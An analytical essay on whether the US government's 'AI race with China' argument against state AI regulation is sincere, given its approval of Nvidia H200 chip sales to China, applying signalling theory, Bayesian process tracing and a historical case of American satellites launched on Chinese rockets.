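# When a government invokes a technology race and sells to its rival: testing whether the race argument is sincere

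## What a race argument claims, and how it can clash with trade policy

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Albergotti, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2025). Three days later he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold certain broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. He argued in its opening section that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. At the signing he told reporters that "there's only going to be one winner" (ClickOrlando, *Trump signs executive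 order to block state AI regulations*, 2025) and named China as the competitor.

In the order, Trump makes a race argument, the claim that a government must loosen a rule, or decline to adopt one, because a rival state would otherwise pull ahead. American officials and companies already made similar arguments about satellites, encryption and supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s, while the US government was deciding how much of that technology foreign rivals could buy or handle.

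A race argument against a rule makes four claims: there is a contest whose outcome matters a great deal, the rule slows one's own side, the delay is long enough to change who is ahead or by how much, and losing that ground would do more harm than the rule would prevent. Someone can believe the contest is real and still doubt that, say, a state disclosure law measurably delays American companies.

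None of the four steps is about trade, but anyone who accepts them has taken a view of how much the lead is worth, and that view affects other decisions too. If the lead over China is the reason to drop safety rules, it is also a reason not to sell China what the lead depends on.

Simple algebra shows when the two positions are consistent. Let *v* be the value of one month of lead. Suppose a safety rule would shorten the lead by *r* months and prevent harm worth *H*, while a chip sale would shorten it by *s* months and bring a benefit worth *B*. Rejecting the rule makes sense if *v* × *r* is greater than *H*, and approving the sale makes sense if *B* is greater than *v* × *s*. Both hold only when *v* is greater than *H*/*r* and less than *B*/*s*, so the sale must bring more benefit per month of lead lost than the rule would. This is possible if the sale brings a large benefit or shortens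 the lead very little. If the sale lengthens the lead, as some of its defenders believe, then *s* is negative and the conflict disappears. People dispute all of these quantities, and they also disagree about what the lead is in.

### Compute, export controls and safety rules

AI depends on compute, the computing power available to train and run models, which analysts measure by the number and speed of chips. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numerical settings by running arithmetic on thousands of chips at once, often for weeks. Running the trained model also takes chip time for every answer. A developer with more compute can therefore train larger models, try more experiments and serve more customers.

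Chris McGuire, one of three analysts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, judged that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. That leaves hardware as the area where the United States has a large lead. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, similarly said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money never had been. Older chips matter too, because developers can link many slower chips into one powerful data centre. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but McGuire estimated that it was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip that China could then buy.

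An export control is a rule that forbids selling a technology abroad or requires a government licence to do so. The controls that matter here cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) described how licensing works in *Export Controls* (2025). An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review the application and recommend approving it, denying it or sending it back without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute process, and the bureau then records the decision. A 1995 White House order gives Commerce the power to make the final decision.

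The bureau's mission, as GAO summarised it, includes national security, economic objectives and American technology leadership, and these aims can conflict. Officials in the other departments told GAO that the bureau had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

How hard a licence is to get depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" officials start from refusal, while under "case-by-case" review they weigh each application. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave Trump's H200 decision legal form by switching from the first policy to the second in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second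 and its "total processing performance", a score that combines calculations per second with the length of the numbers the chip handles, is below 21,000. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

An export licence permits a sale but does not guarantee one. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A sale can also require approval from the buyer's government. The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent needed import licences from Beijing, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import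 licenses*.

Some export controls apply to particular buyers rather than products. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, because American officials reasonably believe that they act, or may come to act, against US national security or foreign policy. A committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy officials, joined by Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations to add or remove. The restrictions vary by organisation, and other agencies keep lists with different effects. For example, Alibaba and Tencent are on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, but Commerce has approved AI chip exports to both.

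Here, a safety rule is any rule that limits or slows a technology's release, sale or use in order to prevent harm. The ones Trump attacked in December 2025 were state laws, since there was no national standard. When he signed his executive order against them, he talked as though the states were demanding permits, saying that companies could not collect "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). But the laws he singled out in the order require developers to disclose or report information, or govern what a model may produce. One of these is Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results. He also directed his advisers to leave some state laws out of the federal legislation they were to draft, including those on child safety and on states' own use of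 AI. So the dispute is mostly about paperwork, liability and the content of outputs, and little of it concerns rules that would stop a company from building a more powerful model.

### Two meanings of "winning"

Two speakers at a conference in Washington in September 2025 meant quite different things by the race with China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the country needed a "metric for winning" and that his was market share. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said there that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios reported both remarks in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

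To Amodei, winning means reaching the most powerful AI first and staying ahead. American policy from 2022 rested on this idea. It aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible," in the words McGuire quotes, by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Krishnan thinks winning means having the world, including China, run on American technology, which is the diffusion argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it most bluntly when he said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) treats his remark as the clearest statement of the new policy.

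Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Tencent would hurt the United States in a race for the most powerful AI, because Tencent could train better models and narrow the gap. The same sale would help the United States in a race for market share, because Tencent's engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would lose a customer whose orders would have helped pay for its next product. Refusing the sale would have the opposite effect in each race.

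AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a military idea of victory, which favours hard controls; an economic one, which makes controls unattractive; and a hybrid, in which a government sells selectively and uses the conditions of sale to build alliances. Concern for market share can also be a reason not to sell. McGuire objects to the H200 decision partly because China, with chips to spare, could build data centres around the world and take business from American cloud companies.

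The effect of safety rules also depends on which race is meant. In a race for capability, a rule that delays training a new model slows the country down, while a disclosure rule may hardly slow it at all. In a race for customers, safety rules could help or hurt. Compliance costs make American products more expensive, but Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, argued at the same conference that the American effort would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust the country's safety framework.

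The diffusion argument can therefore make the chip sale consistent with the race argument, but only for a speaker who also uses it when discussing state law. Trump, however, wrote of "supremacy" in the order and spoke of "one winner" to reporters, and both suggest a contest with an end point, which markets seldom have. The Commerce Department's justifications mix this idea of a race with the diffusion argument. In its January 2026 rule the bureau cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and in the accompanying press release Kessler justified selling by saying it "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Axios' reporters called the race an "all-purpose card" that one can play for almost any position on AI, which is possible largely because "winning" is ambiguous.

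### Is it true, is it sincere, does it decide anything?

Whether the race argument is true, whether the people making it believe it, and whether it drives the decision are three separate questions. People who notice the clash between the sale and the order tend to treat them as one and conclude that the argument is a sham.

A lobbyist may be right that a particular law would slow American companies even if he cares nothing about China and is paid to say so. Evidence on whether a race argument is true has to come from elsewhere, for example from the effect of chip controls on Chinese AI. *Great Power Antinomies* argues that DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 roughly matched a leading American one, either managed without American chips or got them illegally, and that either way the controls had failed to stop China. This argument leaves out the possibility that controls slow a rival without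 stopping it, which is what their defenders claim.

The president, the Commerce Secretary and a chip company's chief executive may make the race argument in identical words, but perhaps only some of them believe it. Sincerity therefore has to be assessed separately for each person.

A belief's influence on policy is separate from its truth and sincerity. An official can sincerely hold a true belief about the race and still approve a sale because the Treasury gets a quarter of the proceeds or because another government wants something. The sale is better evidence about influence than about sincerity, since people often act against beliefs they really have, and it is very weak evidence about truth.

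### Five explanations

A government may loosen a safety rule in the name of a race and also sell to the rival. One explanation is *sincere strategy*, in which the officials believe the reason they give and both decisions follow from it. Some support for this comes from December 2025, when Albergotti reported that some people in the White House thought the chip controls had more or less failed. When China told its companies to stop buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, Huawei gained room to grow, and these officials wanted a chip good enough that Beijing would let it in. Someone who reasons this way can consistently oppose state AI laws and favour the sale.

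*Cover* is a public reason that a speaker offers because it persuades, while another interest drives the decision. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen saw the order this way, calling it a "reward to Big Tech". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that it followed months of lobbying by companies led by OpenAI and Google and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lobbying alone is weak evidence of cover, since companies also lobby for good policy. Trump was open about the commercial side of the chip sale. TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) reproduces his announcement, which presented the sale as a benefit to American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. If there was cover, it is more likely to be in the case for the order than in the case for the sale.

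A *convenient belief* is a reason that people sincerely believe because it suits their interests. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, warned that state laws could hurt American competitiveness with China. He also lobbied Trump, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American chips. Both opinions were good for Nvidia's sales, though he may have fully believed them. The same suspicion applies to the other camp, because Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers who would receive the chips. Convenient belief is harder to detect than cover because the speaker's private papers and public statements will agree.

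Under *divided government*, the contradiction arises because different offices, each consistent in itself, control different decisions. Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations analyst, read the H200 approval as a sign that one side was winning an internal argument about how to view Beijing. A single office can also be divided. In November 2026, The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed his own staff to speed up the approvals. But divided government does not easily explain the two December decisions, because Trump made both himself. David Sacks, his AI adviser, championed the order, and *Great Power Antinomies* places Sacks at the head of the White House camp that regarded chip controls as lost earnings. The same people seem to have been on the winning side in both decisions.

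The *bargaining* reading treats the sale as a concession traded for something else, such as mineral supplies. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American industry needs, and had announced sweeping new export controls on them in October 2025. Trump told President Xi Jinping about the H200 decision and said that Xi had "responded positively". However, Horowitz called the approval a "unilateral concession", which would mean that the United States got nothing in return. This reading also depends on China wanting the chips, and early reports suggested that Beijing might reject the H200 as it had the H20.

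These explanations can all be true at once, since each applies to a particular person and decision, and seldom to a whole government. A chip company may press for a sale because it believes an argument that suits its interests, an adviser may support the sale as strategy, and a president may agree to it because he wants something from Beijing.

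## Seven tests of a stated reason

Public statements cannot settle which of the five explanations is right, but seven tests can turn up evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. The tests draw on research into when listeners can trust a speaker who wants something from them, and on a method political scientists use to weigh evidence from a single case.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

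Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with a sender, who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver, who chooses an action that affects them both.

Suppose a company knows how much a safety rule slows it down, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Congress must decide how far to loosen the rule on the same scale. Congress wants to loosen it by exactly the size of the slowdown, and the company wants 0.1 more. Congress cannot trust an exact figure from the company, because the company would always exaggerate a little, and if Congress subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the company would exaggerate more.

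Rough reports can still be honest. Suppose Congress thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the company says "small" when the slowdown is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. After "small", Congress loosens the rule by 0.15, the middle of that range, and after "large" it loosens the rule by 0.65. A company with a slowdown of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, halfway between the two, so either word suits it equally. With a smaller slowdown it prefers the result of "small", and with a larger one the result of "large", so it has no reason to lie. If *b* is the gap between what the company wants and what Congress wants, here 0.1, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the line reaches zero and Congress learns nothing from the report.

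Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, an honest sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn. Full honesty is possible if they want exactly the same thing, and messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed, according to lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare. "We are in a race with China" is a very rough message, as one would expect from speakers who want looser rules than their listeners do.

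Some statements are harder to fake than others. In one class of economic models, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places these models at one end of a continuum and cheap talk at the other. Sworn testimony and statements to investors fall somewhere in between, because the law punishes some lies in both.

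A speaker can also become believable by giving something up. The economist Michael Spence explained how in 1973, using the example of job applicants. Employers cannot see who is able, but able people find it easier to get a degree, so employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because less able applicants would have to give up too much to get one.

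*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to governments. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will bring punishment at home if broken. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) argued, in response, that mobilisation does both at once, because it costs money and makes winning a war more likely, and that bluffing then becomes possible. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) tested both kinds of signal in a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both affected how resolved they judged a leader to be.

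This research is about governments trying to convince each other, but an official trying to convince the public faces a similar problem. An official who says the lead over China is worth giving up safety rules for could sink a cost by turning down the revenue from chip sales, or tie their hands by announcing in advance what Chinese progress would end the sales.

### How private interests acquire public reasons

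In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist then running the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how people with different motives can support the same rule. Baptists backed laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers backed them because the laws removed their competition. He wrote that an industry can use a well-designed regulation to keep out competitors while citizens believe it serves only the public interest.

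Yandle's cases were mostly about groups that wanted rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) extends his theory to deregulation and finds that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary dramatically between administrations. In a race argument, people who fear China would be the Baptists, and companies that want lighter rules or more customers would be the bootleggers. The Baptists are sincere, so showing that a company profits from a policy does not show that everyone who supports the policy is pretending.

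In *Myths of Empire*, Snyder found a similar process inside governments when he studied why great powers such as Germany and Japan expanded until they damaged themselves. In his account, industries and state bureaucracies wanted different things, such as colonies, a larger navy or economic self-sufficiency. They backed one another's demands and justified the whole package as necessary for national survival. Often the people who made this argument came to believe it, so over several years an argument used as cover can become a convenient belief. Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a post on a political science blog, calls this "blowback".

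Snyder also noticed that these groups often described their rival as both deadly and weak. German naval strategists before the First World War argued that Britain would use its fleet to strangle German trade, yet would not seriously resist a German attempt to catch up. A race argument has the same flaw if it depends on China being both so close that a state disclosure law could let it win and so far behind that a large shipment of chips would not help.

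Exaggeration of this kind is hard to tell from ordinary caution. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, suggested four signs of it, drawing on the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- double standards in judging intelligence
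- circular reasoning, such as citing Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility

Kaufmann thought that officials had chosen intelligence for its political usefulness. He quoted Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, who said of weapons of mass destruction in May 2003, "We settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on." The remark is not a clear case of cover, because Wolfowitz may also have believed in the weapons. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes the common view that the exaggeration worked because of presidential power and public fear, but this does not affect the four signs. According to a chapter on threat inflation published by the Cato Institute, a few groups gain a great deal from alarm while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else, so those groups have more reason to organise.

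### How strongly one piece of evidence counts

In political science, process tracing is the close study of evidence within a single case to decide between explanations of it. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) graded such evidence by whether the prediction it tests is certain and whether it is unique. A prediction is certain if it must come true for the explanation to be right, and unique if no other known explanation makes it.

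A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but one who was in town may be innocent too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A smoking gun in the suspect's hand just after the shot is strong proof of guilt, but a suspect without one may still be guilty. Van Evera calls a test doubly decisive if it can settle the question either way, as film from a bank's security camera can. Most historical evidence is neither certain nor unique, and he calls it a straw in the wind.

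The same clue can fall into different categories, depending on what the researcher assumes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story about a savage murder in which one suspect is a timid man. If timid people never commit savage murders, the man fails a hoop test and is innocent. If they rarely do, his timidity is only straw-in-the-wind evidence of his innocence.

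Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, put numbers on these tests using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In his example, an explanation has a 40% chance of being true, and a certain document would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If the document turns up, the explanation's probability rises to 0.4 × 0.2 divided by (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 73%. If it does not, the probability falls only to about 36%. The document's strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, here 20% to 5%, or 4. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

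In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) think researchers can drop the four categories and estimate the likelihoods directly. They also warn against comparing an explanation with its mere negation. Suspect A's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against A when the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence when the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, a contradictory chip sale may be strong or weak evidence against sincere strategy, depending on which other explanations are considered.

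### The seven tests

The *consistency test* checks whether a speaker applies the race premise even to decisions where doing so is against the interests of the speaker or an ally. A speaker can also pass by explaining any exceptions with a single account of the race. When the speaker has clearly defined winning, the test is close to a hoop test, meaning that failing it nearly rules out sincere strategy. The test is weaker when the speaker has left winning vague, as with Trump's "supremacy", because the speaker may have meant market share.

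The *proportion test* compares the effort officials put into an issue with its effect on the lead. If a rule would shorten the lead by one month and a sale would shorten it by six, a sincere strategist should put more effort into stopping the sale. The test requires estimates of both effects. An official's effort also depends on the job, since a lawyer assigned to challenge state laws will work on those laws even if other things affect the lead more.

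The *cost test* is whether the speaker has given up anything, such as revenue, donors or a promotion, by holding the position. Passing it is strong evidence of sincerity, because few people give up much for a pretext. Failing it means little, since many sincere people never face the choice. Trump's approval of the H200 sale was no financial sacrifice, since the Treasury stood to gain from it.

The *timing test* is whether new strategic information or contact with an interested party came just before a change of position. In Kaufmann's account, President George W. Bush and his senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001 but began their public campaign only in the summer of 2002, so the aim came before the argument. Timing is usually weak evidence. Lobbyists meet officials so often that some meeting precedes almost any decision, and sometimes a lobbyist brings the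 new information. When the Clinton administration moved satellite licensing to the Commerce Department in 1996, critics pointed to donations from the head of a satellite company, but donors also give money to politicians who already agree with them.

The *audience test* compares a speaker's public statements with what they say in private papers, to investors and under oath. A memo that gives a different reason for the policy is very strong evidence that the public reason is a cover, while a memo that repeats the public reason makes this less likely. A change of emphasis proves little. Investors want to hear about revenue, so a chip company can talk to them about sales and to Congress about national strength and mean both.

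The *analysis test* is whether the government carried out the assessment that its stated reason requires. A government that says it loosened a control because the rival can buy the product elsewhere should have found out what the rival can buy. GAO checked for such an assessment when it examined the Clinton administration's looser limits on supercomputer exports. Kaufmann borrowed Van Evera's term "non-evaluation" for debates in which people in power ignore or suppress internal assessments that contradict their policy. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction, but officials never seriously explained why the threat of retaliation would not deter him. A missing assessment is stronger evidence of insincerity when officials had time to make one.

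The *prediction test* has two parts: whether the forecasts behind the argument came true and, if they did not, whether the people who relied on them changed their minds. The second part is better evidence of motive, because sincere people often forecast badly. Snyder contrasts Soviet leaders, who retreated when their picture of the United States proved wrong, with German and Japanese leaders, who pressed on. Both sides in the encryption dispute of the 1990s made forecasts that we can now check.

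The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

| Test | Sincere strategy | Cover | Convenient belief | Divided government | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Applies the premise even where it hurts, or explains exceptions by one account of the race | Applies it only where it helps the hidden interest | Applies it mostly where it suits, and has sincere reasons for the exceptions | Each office is consistent, the government as a whole is not | Applies it except to whatever is up for trade |
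| Proportion | Most effort goes to what moves the lead most | Most effort goes to what the interest values most | Much the same as cover | Each office works hardest on its own task | Effort on the sale follows the talks |
| Cost | Accepts losses | Drops the argument when it becomes expensive | Seldom faces a large cost | Offices lose disputes and keep arguing | Gives up some advantage and gets something identifiable in return |
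| Timing | Changes after new strategic information | Changes after contact with the interest | Changes as the speaker's interests change | Changes when personnel or authority change | Changes around summits and deals |
| Audience | Same reason everywhere | Private papers give another reason | Same reason everywhere | Reasons differ between offices | Private papers mention the trade |
| Analysis | Assessment comes first and affects the decision | No assessment, or one written afterwards | One-sided assessment by people who already agree | Rival assessments from rival offices | Assessment of what the other side will pay |
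| Prediction | Changes view when forecasts fail | Keeps the policy and finds a new reason | Explains the failure away | Each office cites its own successes | Changes policy when the deal fails |

The audience test distinguishes cover from convenient belief most clearly, which is why private papers are so valuable. Sincere strategy and convenient belief give similar results on that test, so telling them apart depends more on the cost and prediction tests.

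### An example with numbers

Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that an official's race argument is equally likely to be sincere strategy or cover, and that the official then approves a sale to the rival. If the chance of such a sale is 0.3 for a sincere strategist and 0.8 for an official using the argument as cover, the probability of sincerity falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27. The probability of cover rises to about 0.73.

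A government sincerely pursuing a race strategy could have made the sale, but the sale is still evidence against sincerity because it was more likely if the race argument was a cover. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, and the sale provides only about 4.

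The 0.3 may also be an average over two kinds of sincere strategist. Suppose half are officials who want the most powerful AI first, with a 0.1 probability of selling, and half are officials who accept the diffusion argument, with a 0.5 probability. After the sale, the probability that the official is of the first kind is about 0.05, and of the second kind about 0.23. The sale is therefore good evidence about which race a sincere official has in mind.

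We can add divided government and bargaining as possible explanations. If the chance of a contradictory sale is 0.7 under divided government and 0.9 under bargaining, the result depends on how we divide the starting probabilities among the explanations.

| Explanation | Chance of the sale | Equal start | After the sale | Sincerity starts at half | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere strategy | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
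| Cover | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Divided government | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Bargaining | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The probability of cover was 0.73 when it was the only alternative to sincerity, and it falls to 0.30 or 0.24 once the other explanations are included. The sale still favours cover over sincerity by eight to three, but it hardly distinguishes cover from divided government or bargaining. Treating the contradiction as proof of lobbying ignores those two explanations. Adding convenient belief would make cover even harder to identify, since a sale that suits the speaker is about as likely under either.

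Other evidence can reverse the result. In the simple comparison between sincerity and cover, sincerity had a probability of 0.27. Suppose the official turns out to have made the race argument at length in private memos. If the chance of that is 0.8 under sincerity and 0.2 under cover, the probability of sincerity rises to 0.60. If convenient belief is also included as an explanation, the memos would raise its probability too.

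It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that after the sale the official's department issues a press release defending it. An analyst might treat the release as new evidence and give it the same probabilities as the sale, 0.3 if the stated reason is sincere and 0.8 if it is a cover. That would lower the probability of sincerity from 0.27 to 0.12. But a department that has approved a sale will almost always defend it. If the chance of a defence, given the sale, is 0.9 under sincerity and 0.95 under cover, the probability of sincerity falls only from 0.27 to 0.26. Bennett notes that evidence wholly determined by other evidence adds nothing, and Fairfield and Charman tell researchers to judge each new item given everything they have already counted.

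Some of the seven tests overlap, so an official who opposes state laws but approves the chip sale may fail both the consistency test and the proportion test because of that one choice. Four independent findings as strong as the sale would lower the probability that the race argument is sincere from 0.5 to about 0.02, while four descriptions of the same sale should leave it near 0.27. Private memos, investor statements and the dates of meetings are useful because they come from different sources, although the same talking point can appear in all of them.

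### Why motive matters

A paid lobbyist can be right, so motives don't matter when outsiders can check the claim. Anyone can read Colorado's AI law, for instance, to see what it requires.

Many claims in a race argument are harder to check. A company may say that a rule would delay its next model by six months, or an official may cite intelligence about a rival's progress. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating such testimony as evidence that a person said something, then asking how likely that person was to say it if it were false. In one of their examples, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress passed a reform because the president persuaded the public. If the president's staff had instead bribed Congress, the adviser might well tell the same story.

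Suppose a listener gives the company's claim about the six-month delay a probability of 0.5 before the company speaks. A sincere company would have a 0.9 chance of making the claim if it were true and a 0.1 chance if it were false, while a company using it as cover would have a 0.9 chance of making it either way. After the company makes the claim, its probability rises to 0.9 if the listener is sure the company is sincere, but only to about 0.57 if the listener puts the chance of sincerity at 0.27. It stays at 0.5 if the listener is sure the company is using the claim as cover. The probability never falls below 0.5, so a bad motive is a reason to ignore the testimony but doesn't make the claim false.

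Knowing a government's motive also helps to predict what it will do next. Officials who want their country to build the most powerful AI first should stop selling chips if the sales help Chinese developers catch up. Officials who accept the diffusion argument should stop if Chinese engineers move to Huawei's chips anyway. If the government allowed the sales in exchange for rare earths, they may end when the mineral shortage does. If it allowed them as a favour to industry, they will probably continue for as long as industry has influence.

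### Where the tests fail

Governments control much of the evidence. Kaufmann found that the Bush administration publicised intelligence that supported its case and suppressed intelligence that did not. Outsiders may therefore conclude that a government made no assessment when a classified one exists, or be impressed by an assessment that officials released because it agreed with them. In the encryption debate of the 1990s, officials defended the controls partly with classified information that most of their critics could not see.

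Hidden motives create a similar problem. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to take the Philippines. Some historians say there was no conspiracy because no diary, private letter or official archive mentions one. Others reply that good conspirators leave no records. The lack of a record is evidence against a conspiracy only to the extent that we would expect a conspiracy to leave one. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on misperception make a similar point about propaganda, which is hard to study because it is concealed. An official who expects investigators to read an email has good reason to repeat the public argument in it, and the audience test will then make a cover story look sincere.

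A sincere speaker can fail some of these tests. Van Evera warns that a true explanation can fail a test because some other force hides its effect. For example, an adviser who opposed a chip sale and lost the argument may defend it in public out of loyalty, and so fail the consistency test. The prediction test is hard to interpret because acting on a warning can prevent what it predicts. If officials loosen a rule to avoid losing a race and the country does not lose, the warning may have been wrong or the looser rule may have helped.

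The probabilities are partly guesses. If the chance of a sale under sincere strategy were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the probability of sincerity would end at 0.43 instead of 0.27. Bennett reports the objection that such numbers give a false sense of precision, and Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning them involves a good deal of arbitrariness. They suggest trying several starting probabilities to see whether the conclusion holds, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, relays political scientist Macartan Humphreys's reply that researchers have to make these judgments anyway and that the numbers make them visible.

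The most serious mistake is to treat a government as one mind. An administration's private papers were written by many people, some of whom argued with each other, so they cannot show what "the administration" believed. Even a single official may have several motives. Fairfield and Charman handle mixed motives by dividing them into mutually exclusive possibilities: mainly the first motive, both but mostly the first, both about equally, both but mostly the second, or mainly the second. An analyst who applied this to a chip sale might find that an official acted mostly on strategy and partly to please an industry. This is often more accurate than calling the official's stated reason "sincere" or "cover", though less satisfying.

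## American satellites on Chinese rockets, 1988 to 2014

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. An American Titan, an American Delta and a European Ariane rocket all failed that spring, and President Ronald Reagan then took commercial satellites off the shuttle. American companies led the world in building commercial communications satellites, but their customers now had too few rockets to put them in orbit. China had launched its own satellites since 1970, and the state-owned China Great Wall Industry Corporation was offering Long March rockets to foreign customers.

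In September 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would let China launch three American-built satellites, one for the Hong Kong company AsiaSat and two for Australia. Kan's *China* (2003), a Congressional Research Service chronology, lists the conditions. China signed an agreement on protecting American technology that December. A month later it agreed to launch no more than nine American-built satellites through 1994 and to charge prices "on a par" with those of Western companies. These limits protected American rocket makers from cheap competition, while satellite makers wanted as many launches as possible.

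The main security risk was that American engineers who helped China launch satellites safely might also improve its missiles. To reduce this risk, the US government limited what the engineers could discuss and sent Defense Department monitors to most of the launches. China built the Long March from the same boosters as its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In 1998 the CIA compared satellite launchers with ICBMs in eleven categories of technology and found that six, including engines and propellants, were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to the missile.

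These limits were the safety rules in this case, and the race argument against them involved two rivals. American satellite makers' commercial rivals were mainly European companies, and the American firms argued that slow licensing would cost them sales. China was the military rival, but also the launch provider and, increasingly, the customer. An official could sincerely believe that staying ahead of Europe justified looser rules towards China, as long as China's missile engineers learned little from the contact.

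### Sanctions with exceptions

After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress suspended exports to China of satellites for launch and of all military goods on the State Department's Munitions List. The president could waive the ban in the national interest. George H. W. Bush issued three waivers and Bill Clinton ten, for 20 satellite projects in all. Over time, more of the waivers covered satellites that China would use as well as launch.

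In August 1993 Clinton imposed separate sanctions because China had sent Pakistan equipment for the M-11 missile. The State and Commerce Departments disagreed over whether these stopped all satellite exports, as State held, or none. Norman Augustine, chairman of the satellite maker Martin Marietta, complained to Vice President Al Gore that the sanctions made American companies look like "an unreliable supplier". Michael Armstrong, chief executive of Hughes, another satellite maker, said he had asked Clinton to review them. In November Clinton accepted a compromise from his National Security Council that let two satellites under Commerce's control go ahead but blocked five under State's control.

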